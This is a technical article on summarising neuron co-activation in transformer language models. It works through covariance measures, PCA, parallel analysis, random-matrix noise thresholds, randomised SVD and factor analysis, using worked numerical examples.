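# Principal components, factor analysis and non-negative factorisation as summaries of neuron co-activation in language models

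## Neuron co-activation and the cost of listing every pair

Neuron co-activation is the tendency of two or more neurons in a neural network to be active on the same inputs. Researchers study it in large language models because a single neuron seldom has one clear meaning, and neurons that fire together may better show what a model represents. But a language model of modest size has several hundred thousand neurons and therefore around a hundred billion pairs, far more than anyone can read.

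Principal component analysis (PCA), factor analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) reduce that list to a small number of patterns in the neurons' joint activity. Each pattern gives every neuron a weight. A pattern may correspond to a group of neurons that serve the same purpose in the model. It may also come from a few extreme values, the position of words in the text, the frequency of common words or the arithmetic of the method. The weights alone are not enough to identify the cause.

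### Neurons and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts them one at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block (often "MLP", for multilayer perceptron), which works on every token separately. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, locate the neurons inside the feed-forward block. The block multiplies the vector it receives, h, by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original width:

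m = φ(W_in h + b_in), output = W_out m + b_out

Each entry of m is a neuron, and its value on a token is the neuron's activation on that token. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word "neuron" more broadly, for a single output dimension of any component. A layer of the older model BERT has 768 neurons under that definition, but they are not neurons in the narrower sense used here.

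Those 768 numbers belong to the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer. Every attention block and every feed-forward block adds its output to this vector, so *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a running sum. To study either the neurons or the residual stream, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and fills in an activation matrix, with one row per token and one column per neuron or per residual-stream coordinate. The columns of the two matrices differ in kind, which is easy to forget because the same software runs PCA on both.

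Neurons differ from the coordinates of the residual stream because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If the residual stream's coordinates were rotated and the weight matrices on either side adjusted to compensate, the model would make the same predictions, apart from details of normalisation, so in principle no set of coordinates is special. Doing the same to the neurons would change what the model computes, so neurons are said to form a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, looking for small sets of units that reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets of neurons they found were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of coordinates in the feed-forward output, the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. They hypothesise that the privileged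 basis explains this difference.

A pattern of weights over neurons directly shows which neurons belong to a co-activating group. The largest weights in a pattern over residual-stream coordinates do not identify neurons. Such a pattern is a direction to which attention blocks and many thousands of neurons in earlier layers have all contributed.

Neurons are also an imperfect unit of analysis. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. A neuron then helps represent several features, and a feature is spread over several neurons.

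A popular response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a few directions out of a large learned set. It computes a longer vector f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), where the nonlinear function g leaves most entries at zero. Each remaining entry is the amount of one direction used in the reconstruction. However, with an improved method for scoring each unit's influence, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits for verb agreement that were about as small as circuits of SAE features. The test covered only four simple sentence templates.

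### Covariance, correlation and joint firing

There are at least three common ways to measure neuron co-activation. Here x_ti is the activation of neuron i on token t, μ_i and σ_i are that neuron's mean and standard deviation, and N is the number of tokens.

- Covariance: C_ij = (1/N) Σ_t (x_ti − μ_i)(x_tj − μ_j)
- Correlation: ρ_ij = C_ij / (σ_i σ_j)
- Joint firing rate: the share of tokens on which x_ti and x_tj both exceed some threshold

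Covariance grows with the size of the activations. Correlation removes size and runs from −1 to 1. The joint firing rate ignores everything except whether each neuron is above the threshold. An invented example with six neurons and eight tokens is enough to make them disagree (the threshold is zero):

| Pair | Activations on tokens 1 to 8 | Covariance | Correlation | Joint firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
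| A and B | A: 8 8 8 0 0 0 0 0; B: 8 8 0 8 0 0 0 0 | 7.00 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| C and D | C: 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1; D: 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| E and F | E: 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2; F: 1 1 2 2 1 1 2 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The six neurons form fifteen pairs, and a different pair ranks highest on each measure. A and B have the highest covariance because their values are large, even though each fires once without the other. C and D have identical activations and fire on only one token. E and F are active on every token, but the value of one gives no information about the value of the other.

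The last case shows why a raw joint firing rate misleads, because two neurons that are always on will always be on together. The usual correction is to subtract the rate expected by chance, which is the product of the two separate firing rates. The difference is the covariance of the two neurons' activations after they are converted to ones and zeros, so the correction leads back to the first measure.

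There is no single correct choice between covariance and correlation, but the choice affects the results. An analysis of covariances mostly reflects neurons with large swings in activation, while an analysis of correlations gives every neuron equal weight, including those that hardly vary and whose small movements may be noise. Studies of neurons mostly report correlations, whereas PCA uses covariances by default, and a pair that stands out in one may go unnoticed in the other.

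### Counting the pairs in Llama-3.1-8B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, introduced the family that includes Llama-3.1-8B. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reprints the model's configuration: 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates and 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward block. A set of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Describing co-activation with k patterns instead, here 100, takes one weight per neuron for each pattern, or nk numbers.

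| | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Pairs | 102,753,280 | 105,226,469,376 |
| Storage at 4 bytes per pair | 0.41 gigabytes | 421 gigabytes |
| Weights in a 100-pattern model | 1,433,600 | 45,875,200 |

Computing co-activation for every pair of neurons within one layer takes little extra computation. Each token adds one multiplication per pair, about 103 million, and running the model on that token already takes roughly 8 billion, one per parameter. The whole list therefore adds a little over 1 per cent to the work and fits on a laptop. A person reading one pair per second without a break would need more than three years to finish it.

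Including pairs across layers takes about thirteen times as many multiplications as running the model, and the results do not fit in the memory of most single machines. A reader who took three years to go through one layer's pairs would need about 3,300 years for the whole model's. Summarising the pairs as patterns shortens the list by a factor of about 72 for one layer and about 2,300 for the whole model. Even one layer's 1.4 million weights are too many to read, so people usually look at only the twenty or so largest in each pattern, which makes 2,000 entries.

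Ordinary PCA computes the covariance of every pair of neurons before it summarises any of them. Only streaming or randomised algorithms avoid this. The standard method still saves the reader time, because the summary is shorter than a list of every pair.

Another way to shorten the list is to choose the neurons beforehand. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports correlations only among feed-forward neurons that respond selectively to semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. Pairs that shared a role had a mean correlation of about 0.24, and pairs with different roles about 0.10. The difference is small, and because the neurons were selected using PCA, these averages give little idea of how correlated a typical pair in the model is.

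### An enumeration across training runs

Researchers have computed lists of this size, but between models rather than within one. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights end up with the same neurons. The study used five copies of GPT2-medium, a small model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, and correlated each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy with every neuron in the other four. That makes about 9.7 billion pairs per comparison and nearly 39 billion in all.

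The text was 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection, without padding, line breaks or the marker that opens each sequence. At four bytes a value, the activations of just two models would fill about 79 terabytes, so Gurnee and colleagues never stored them. A correlation depends only on a few sums:

ρ = (Σxy − n x̄ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n x̄²) √(Σy² − n ȳ²))

They kept running totals for each neuron and each pair of neurons, discarded each batch of activations after adding it to the totals, and divided at the end. This avoids storing all the activations but doesn't reduce the number of multiplications.

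They then kept only each neuron's strongest correlation in each of the other models. With so many candidates, some correlations will be high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline, which was the neuron's strongest correlation with a randomly mixed version of the other model's layers that no longer has the original individual neurons. The neuron's "excess correlation" is the average difference over the four models. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5.

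The cut-off is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and it strongly affects the result. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on five copies of GPT-2 Small with 5 million tokens. At their last checkpoint, 11.33 per cent of neurons passed at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71 per cent at 0.5 and 2.41 per cent at 0.6. A percentage of "universal" neurons or a count of co-active pairs therefore means little without its cut-off.

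In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues described the computation needed for all pairwise correlations as a barrier to studying larger models. They suggested comparing only layers at similar depth, where they had found most of the best matches. Two years later Dravid and colleagues computed all pairs on about 10 million tokens for models of up to about 30 billion parameters and 2 million neurons, or some 4 trillion correlations for the largest models. They dropped the threshold and kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7, so ten times as many neurons gave only three to five times as many matches. When they shuffled the token positions in one of the two models, the count fell to roughly 20 to 100.

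A well-equipped group can therefore now list every pair, but neither team tried to read its list. Keeping only each neuron's best partner shortens the list drastically but loses information about groups. If twelve neurons fire together, each has eleven partners, and ten of them are left out of its record. Gurnee and colleagues found such groups when they inspected individual neurons. Many neurons that respond to one particular word have near-duplicates in the same model, and 105 neurons respond to the marker at the beginning of a sequence. PCA and related methods, called low-rank because they rebuild a large table from a few patterns, are meant to find such groups.

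### What a low-rank summary gives up

A summary with few patterns is most likely to miss isolated pairs. If every neuron is scaled to a variance of 1 and k neurons all correlate with one another at ρ, their common pattern has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Two exact duplicates therefore reach 2, while a hundred neurons with a mutual correlation of only 0.1 reach 10.9. PCA ranks patterns by variance, so it places the hundred weakly correlated neurons far above the duplicates, even though the duplicates may well be more interesting. Factor analysis and NMF use other criteria, but with 100 patterns for 14,336 neurons they cannot give every pair its own pattern either.

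The leading patterns also miss neurons that fire together but rarely, for a related reason. Two neurons that take the value 1 on the same ten tokens in a million, and 0 on all others, have a correlation of 1 but a covariance of 0.00001. Rescaling to correlations raises the pair only to the level of the duplicates in the previous paragraph. The pair would appear among the leading patterns only if their activations were enormous or many other neurons fired with them.

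A list of neuron pairs can miss dependence among three neurons. If neurons A and B each fire on half of all tokens, independently, and C fires whenever exactly one of them does, every pairwise correlation is zero, yet any two of the neurons determine the third. PCA and factor analysis use only means and covariances, so they cannot distinguish this arrangement from three unrelated neurons. Listing triples instead is hardly practical, since a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 491 billion of them. Larger sets are harder still. Finding groups by ablation, which means switching neurons off and watching the model's output, would in principle require trying every combination. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi class this problem as NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

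## Principal component analysis: directions of greatest variance

PCA turns a table of covariances into a short list of weighted sums of neurons. The first principal component (PC1) is the set of weights whose weighted sum varies most from token to token. PC2 is the set whose sum varies most among those at right angles to PC1, and each later component is chosen the same way, at right angles to all earlier ones. A neuron's weight in a component is its loading, and the weighted sum on a token is that token's score. The squared weights in a component add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance.

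*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) describes PCA in three steps: arranging the data as a matrix, subtracting each variable's mean, and computing either the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix or the singular value decomposition of the data. Both computations give the same components, as does defining PCA as the best way to rebuild the data from a few patterns.

### Three definitions and why they agree

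Let X be the activation matrix after centring, with N rows (tokens) and n columns (neurons). For a weight vector w of length 1, the scores are Xw and their variance is

(1/N)(Xw)ᵀ(Xw) = wᵀCw, where C = (1/N)XᵀX

The raised T swaps rows and columns. C is the covariance matrix because centring turns the products of columns into covariances, as *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) explains.

**Eigenvectors.** An eigenvector of C is a direction v that C stretches without turning, so Cv = λv, and the stretch λ is its eigenvalue. Because C is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ at right angles to one another. Put their eigenvalues in descending order and express w in terms of them:

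wᵀCw = λ₁(v₁ᵀw)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀw)² + … + λₙ(vₙᵀw)²

The squared terms add up to 1, so the variance is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It cannot exceed λ₁, and it reaches λ₁ when w = v₁, so PC1 is v₁. For directions at right angles to v₁, the first term is zero, so v₂ has the greatest variance among them. The remaining components follow in the same way, in order of eigenvalue.

**Singular vectors.** Any matrix can be written as X = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is diagonal, with entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … called singular values. Substituting this into C gives

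C = (1/N) V S UᵀU S Vᵀ = V (S²/N) Vᵀ

because UᵀU is the identity matrix. The columns of V are the eigenvectors of C, and λᵢ = sᵢ²/N. As Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, points out, this route reaches the components without forming C at all.

A matrix has rank k or less if all its rows are mixtures of the same k patterns. Keeping the k largest singular values of X and setting the rest to zero gives the closest such matrix to X in total squared error (the Eckart-Young theorem). The remaining error is N(λₖ₊₁ + … + λₙ).

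The rows of a rank-k matrix lie in some k-dimensional subspace, and the closest point in that subspace to a row of X is the row's perpendicular projection. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the row equals the squared length of the projection plus the squared error. The total squared length of the rows is fixed, so the subspace with the smallest total squared error is the one that contains the most variance. The variance inside a k-dimensional subspace is a sum of eigenvalues, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and these multipliers add up to k. The sum is largest when the first k eigenvalues have a multiplier of 1, which happens when the subspace is spanned by v₁ to vₖ.

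### Six neurons with two causes

Suppose that neurons 1 to 3 share one cause and neurons 4 to 6 share another. Each cause has a variance of 1, the two causes have a covariance of 0.2, and each neuron has some variation of its own with a variance of 0.5. The covariance matrix is then:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
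| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) sums each row. Every row sums to 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 4.1, so the vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.1. Multiplying by (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) gives 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9 in the first three rows and −2.9 in the last three, so this vector has eigenvalue 2.9. A difference between two neurons in the same group, such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), has eigenvalue 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and four mutually orthogonal directions share this eigenvalue.

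| Component | Loadings (divide PC1 and PC2 by √6 for length 1) | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.1 | 45.6% |
| PC2 | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 2.9 | 32.2% |
| PC3 to PC6 | differences within a group | 0.5 each | 5.6% each |

The largest loadings on PC1 include all six neurons, and PC2 is one group minus the other, so neither component isolates a single group. Someone who looked up the largest loadings on PC1 might conclude that all six neurons serve one purpose.

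The groups can still be recovered from the two components together. Adding the loadings of PC1 and PC2 gives a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and subtracting them gives a multiple of (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Scaled to length 1, each of these group directions has a variance of 3.5, which is less than PC1's 4.1, so PCA does not return them. Their scores also have a correlation of 0.17, whereas the scores of principal components are always uncorrelated.

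If the covariance between the groups is c, the eigenvalue of "all six together" is 3.5 + 3c and that of "one group minus the other" is 3.5 − 3c. At c = −0.2 the second eigenvalue is larger, so "one group minus the other" becomes PC1. At c = 0 both equal 3.5, and every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is an equally valid pair of principal components. Software still returns one pair, which depends on rounding or on chance variation in the sample.

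An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie has much the same effect. At c = 0.01 the eigenvalues are 3.53 and 3.47, a gap of 0.06. With 1,000 independent tokens and normally distributed activations, the standard error of each eigenvalue is about 0.16, so a second sample of text could easily give differently rotated components.

The axes also depend on how many neurons each group has. With c again at 0.2, adding a seventh neuron to the second group changes PC1's loadings to about 0.26 on the first three neurons and 0.45 on the other four. The two causes haven't changed, but the larger group has more variance, so its neurons have larger loadings on PC1.

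PCA therefore identifies a subspace, here the plane that contains both groups. It can do so because of the wide gap between 2.9 and 0.5. Within that plane, PCA requires the axes to be at right angles and the first to have as much variance as possible, and these requirements have nothing to do with causes. Factor analysts often rotate the axes to a "simple structure", in which each axis has a few large loadings and many small ones.

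Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate a related limit with three datasets that have the same principal components. The first is a single normally distributed cloud, the second is a mixture of several clouds, and the third traces the outline of a dinosaur. PCA describes the single cloud completely but misses the separate clouds and the outline, because the covariances don't capture them.

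### Negative loadings

Neurons 4 to 6 have negative loadings on PC2, although every covariance in the table is positive. When all covariances are positive, all of PC1's loadings are positive too. Every later component is at right angles to PC1, so it must have both positive and negative loadings.

Loadings of opposite sign do not show that one set of neurons inhibits the other. Neurons in the same feed-forward block do not feed into one another, so on a given token none can inhibit another directly. Even a real negative covariance would show only that two neurons tend to be above their averages on different tokens. To find out whether a neuron in an earlier layer suppresses one in a later layer, a researcher has to change the earlier neuron and measure the later one. The overall sign of a component also has no meaning, since reversing all its loadings leaves its variance unchanged.

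### Centring and rescaling

Without centring, PCA works on the matrix C + μμᵀ, where μ is the vector of the neurons' means. If each of the six neurons had a mean activation of 2, this would add 4 to every entry of the table and 24 to the eigenvalue of "all six together". PC1's eigenvalue would then be 28.1 out of a total of 33, or 85 per cent, mainly because the neurons have positive averages. At c = −0.2, "all six together" would be the first component, with an eigenvalue of 26.9, even though the groups vary in opposite directions. Centring removes this effect, so a reader should check that an analysis included it before interpreting a dominant first component.

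Rescaling each neuron to unit variance replaces covariances with correlations. In the six-neuron example this changes only the scale, because all the variances are equal. If neuron 1's values were ten times as large, its variance would be 150 and PC1 would be almost entirely that neuron, with a loading of about 0.995 on it and no more than 0.07 on any other. Rescaling would restore the original result.

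Rescaling produces extreme values for neurons that fire rarely. A neuron that fires equally strongly on ten tokens in a million, and is otherwise at zero, reaches about 316 standard deviations each time it fires. Values this large interfere with the methods used to decide how many components are real.

### Choosing the number of components

The simplest way to choose the number of components is to keep enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90 per cent. In the six-neuron example that takes five components, because four explain only 88.9 per cent. Three of those five have the same variance, 0.5, as the component left out, so their directions are arbitrary, and they contain only the neurons' private variation.

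The first few components can account for a large share of the variance even when the variables have no common cause. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulated 100 unrelated variables over 100 time steps. Half were random walks, in which each value is the last one plus a random step, and half were pure noise. The first three components accounted for 38 per cent of the variance.

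Parallel analysis sets a threshold by comparing the data with a scrambled copy. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) lays it out as an algorithm:

1. Shuffle the values in each column separately, so that each neuron keeps its values but loses its connection with the others.
2. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and repeat with fresh shuffles, by default 19 times.
3. Keep PC1 if its singular value exceeds the largest first singular value from the shuffled copies.
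4. Compare PC2 with the second singular values in the same way, and stop at the first component that fails.

If the data have no real structure, the original has a one in twenty chance of ranking first against 19 shuffles, which gives the usual 5 per cent error rate for PC1. For the six neurons, shuffling brings all eigenvalues close to 1.5. With 1,000 tokens, chance variation raises the largest to about 1.74, so parallel analysis keeps the components with eigenvalues of 4.1 and 2.9 and rejects the rest.

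Parallel analysis is stricter than the older Kaiser rule, which keeps every eigenvalue of the correlation matrix above 1 and ignores sampling error. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used parallel analysis on AI models' benchmark scores. In a set of six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which passes the Kaiser rule, but in 5 per cent of the shuffled copies the second eigenvalue was 1.92 or more. Parallel analysis therefore kept one component.

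Parallel analysis can also be too strict. Shuffled neurons keep their full variance of 1.5, although only 0.5 of it is private, so the threshold is higher than the true noise level. A third pattern with an eigenvalue of 1.2 would be well above the noise level of 0.5 but still fall below the threshold. Statisticians use the term shadowing when strong patterns raise the threshold and hide weak ones in this way.

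Dobriban (2017) proved in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* that parallel analysis finds all patterns clearly above the noise, provided that the samples are independent, each pattern involves many variables, and the number of variables does not become negligible next to the number of samples. Studies of neurons tend to break the last condition. For example, 10 million tokens give about 700 tokens per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Dobriban's simulations show that the method does not always work with so few variables per sample, and he expects it to miss weaker patterns rather than produce extra ones.

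### The Marchenko-Pastur noise edge

Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large random tables, offers a threshold without any shuffling. It starts from the spiked covariance model, in which the true covariance matrix is equal noise in every direction plus a few strong patterns:

Σ = σ²I + θ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + θₖuₖuₖᵀ

Here σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, each u is a direction and each θ is the extra variance along it. With no patterns at all, every true eigenvalue would equal σ². The eigenvalues of a finite sample nevertheless spread out, because random noise always produces some accidental correlations. For large n and N with a fixed ratio q = n/N, they fill the Marchenko-Pastur range:

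σ²(1 − √q)² to σ²(1 + √q)²

An eigenvalue above the upper end, the noise edge, is evidence of a pattern. However, a pattern emerges from the noise only if its true eigenvalue, σ² + θ, exceeds σ²(1 + √q). For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with σ² = 1, the figures are:

| Tokens | q | Range of noise eigenvalues | Smallest true eigenvalue that PCA can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,336 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 2 |
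| 143,360 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.77 to 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 1.04 |

When there are as many tokens as neurons, a pair of exact duplicate neurons, whose eigenvalue is 2, is right at the limit of detection. With 10 million tokens, even a pair with a correlation of 0.05 can be detected. A long run of text will yield a very large number of components above the edge, so the test is little help in choosing which of them are worth reading.

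Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to language models in *EigenTrack*, which compares the eigenvalues of a model's recent activations with the Marchenko-Pastur range to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers. Their detector scored 0.82 to 0.94 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They justify the noise model partly by saying that normalisation inside transformers centres the activations. But standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean across one token's coordinates, whereas PCA requires subtracting each coordinate's mean across tokens. Their argument also does not account for the dependence between successive tokens. A researcher who uses the edge of the range to count components needs the noise model to be correct, but the detector can work without that because it learns from labelled examples which spectra go with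 false answers.

### Correlated tokens

Successive tokens come from the same sentence and document, so their activations are not independent. If each neuron changes slowly through a text, a million tokens contain much less information than a million independent samples, and chance correlations between neurons are larger than the standard formula gives.

Hisakado and Kaneko (2023), in *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series*, calculated the effect for noise in which the correlation between two values falls as rᵈ with the distance d between them. In the notation used here, the variance of the noise eigenvalues is

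q(1 + r²)/(1 − r²)

instead of q. At r = 0.5 this equals the spread from independent samples with 1.7 times fewer tokens, and at r = 0.9 with 9.5 times fewer. If the correlation falls more slowly, as a power of distance with an exponent of 1/2 or less, the largest noise eigenvalue has no finite limit. *On the Marčenko-Pastur law for linear time series* (2013) extends the law to samples that are correlated in time, but to use such a correction on a language model a researcher would need to know how quickly each neuron's correlation fades.

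Parallel analysis has the same weakness. Shuffling each column is meant to break the link between neurons, but it also breaks the link between neighbouring tokens. The shuffled copies then have smaller chance correlations than the original data, so too many components pass. Two simple remedies are to sample one token per document, or to shift each neuron's whole record by a random amount, which preserves the link between neighbouring tokens. Dobriban mentions geneticists who shuffle blocks of data for a similar purpose.

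### Heavy tails

The Marchenko-Pastur edge also holds only if extreme values are rare enough. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, proved that when the tails are so heavy that the average fourth power of the entries is infinite, the largest eigenvalues follow the largest entries of the table. The top components then reflect individual extreme values. *Extreme eigenvalues of sparse, heavy tailed random matrices* (2015) shows that zeros can soften this effect, because whether the top eigenvalues stay at the edge depends on how sparse the data are as well as on how heavy their tails are.

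No sample of activations contains infinite values, so the more useful result concerns a single large entry. Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, in *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, found that one entry of size S in a table of unit-variance noise leaves the top eigenvalue at the edge as long as S is below (nN)^(1/4). Above that size, the top eigenvalue becomes

λ = (q + S²/N)(1 + N/S²)

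For 14,336 neurons and a million tokens, the critical size is about 346. A single entry of 1,000 among the 14 billion would raise the top eigenvalue to 2.03, above the noise edge of 1.25. Biroli and colleagues also considered a financial example with 500 uncorrelated series of 1,000 observations each and the heavy tails typical of price changes within a day. The top eigenvalue was about 8, compared with a noise edge of 2.914.

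Parallel analysis handles a lone extreme value better, because shuffling moves the value without removing it, so the threshold rises too. It fails when several neurons have extreme values on the same token. Suppose ten neurons each reach 300 standard deviations on the same token out of the million. Shuffling scatters the ten values over different tokens, where each is below the critical size. In the original data they fall on one token, and the same formula, with S² multiplied by ten, gives an eigenvalue of 1.93. Parallel analysis would keep that component even though it describes only one token.

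Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, proposes replacing each value by its rank within its column before running parallel analysis. An extreme value then counts only as the highest rank, however large it is. In Jha's simulations, ordinary parallel analysis sets its threshold too high when tails are heavy or when one pattern is much stronger than the others, and using ranks reduces both problems. However, the method assumes continuous data, so neurons that are exactly zero on most tokens would need a rule for ties. It also still shuffles tokens as if they were independent.

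### Computing components without all the pairs

PCA requires only the products of the covariance matrix with a few vectors. A program can compute these one token at a time, without building the full matrix.

Randomised singular value decomposition uses this fact. *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) describes the general idea as deriving a small matrix that captures the essential information in a large one. To find 100 components of neuron activity, one version works as follows:

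1. Draw 110 random directions, ten more than necessary for safety, as the columns of a matrix Ω.
2. For each token's activation vector x, compute the 110 numbers xᵀΩ, multiply them by x, and add the result to a running total. After all tokens, and a correction for the means, the total equals NCΩ, although the program has never stored C.
3. Replace the columns of the total by perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same subspace.
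4. Go through the tokens again and compute the 110-by-110 covariance matrix of the scores along these columns. Its eigenvectors, converted back to neuron weights, approximate the principal components.

Multiplying by C stretches each component in proportion to its eigenvalue, so the random directions turn towards the leading components. For all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, each pass takes about 100 million multiplications per token, roughly a thousandth of the number needed for the full list of pairs. The activations for 10 million tokens would fill 18 terabytes, so a second pass usually means running the model again. *Finding structure with randomness* (2009) reports that randomised methods need a constant number of passes over the data, sometimes only one, whereas the number for classical methods grows with k.

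The accuracy of the result depends on the gaps between eigenvalues, and extra multiplications by C improve it. In the six-neuron example, the plane containing PC1 and PC2 converges much faster than the axes within it. Each multiplication by C multiplies the size of the unwanted directions relative to PC2 by 0.5/2.9, or 0.17, so after three multiplications it is down to about half a per cent. The size of PC2 relative to PC1 is multiplied by 2.9/4.1, or 0.71, each time, so 3 per cent of PC2 is still mixed in after ten multiplications.

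Streaming methods process each token once and update their estimate as they go. The simplest, Oja's rule, keeps a weight vector w, adds a small multiple of each new x in proportion to the score xᵀw, then scales w back to length 1. It needs very little memory but is sensitive to step size. A steadier method stacks the current k components, scaled by their singular values, on top of the next batch of tokens, computes the singular value decomposition of the resulting small matrix, and keeps the top k components.

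| Method, for 100 components | Memory for one layer | Memory for all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of pairs | 410 megabytes | 421 gigabytes |
| Randomised, 110 directions | 13 megabytes | 404 megabytes |
| Batches of 1,000 tokens | 63 megabytes | 2 gigabytes |
| Oja's rule, 100 directions | 6 megabytes | 184 megabytes |

These figures assume four bytes per number and exclude the model. The full list gives exact components, and there is little reason to avoid it for a single layer. The approximate method that works in batches discards whatever falls outside the top k after every batch, so it can lose a pattern that is weak in each batch but would rank among the top k over the whole text.

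## Factor analysis: shared and private variance

PCA ranks directions by total variance, so a single neuron that varies a lot independently of the others can become a component. Factor analysis splits each neuron's variance into a part shared with other neurons and a private part. It explains the shared part with a few common factors, which are unobserved variables that each drive several neurons.

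### The factor model and how to fit it

With n neurons and k factors, the model for the activations on one token is

x = μ + Wz + ε

Here μ holds the neurons' means, z holds the values of the k factors on that token, and W is a table of loadings with one row per neuron and one column per factor. The last term, ε, is noise that is private to each neuron. The model assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. It also assumes that the noise terms are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. Their variances fill the diagonal matrix Ψ, so the covariance matrix is

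C = WWᵀ + Ψ

Off the diagonal, Ψ is zero, and the factors alone have to account for every covariance between two different neurons. On the diagonal, a neuron's variance is the sum of its squared loadings plus its private variance. For the six neurons with two causes, two factors reproduce the covariance matrix exactly:

| Neurons | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Private variance |
|---|---|---|---|
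| 1 to 3 | 0.775 | 0.632 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.775 | −0.632 | 0.5 |

Two neurons in the same group have a covariance of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and two in different groups have 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Unlike PCA loadings, factor loadings are not scaled to length 1, because their size reflects how much variance the factor explains.

The usual way to fit the model is to assume that factors and noise are normally distributed and to look for the W and Ψ under which the observed data are most probable. If S is the covariance matrix of the sample, this means maximising

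−(N/2)[log det C + tr(C⁻¹S)]

where det is the determinant and tr the sum of the diagonal. There is no direct formula for the answer, so programs improve a guess step by step:

1. Start with some W and Ψ.
2. Estimate the factor values on each token as ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ).
3. Regress every neuron on the estimated factors, with a correction for their uncertainty. The coefficients become the new W, and the variance left over becomes the new Ψ.
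4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

The formula in step 2 divides each neuron's activation by its private variance, so a noisy neuron has little influence on the estimated factors. The likelihood depends on the data only through S, so a program can compute a layer's covariance matrix once and reuse it for every repetition. A researcher can choose k by fitting the model to some documents and checking how probable it makes others.

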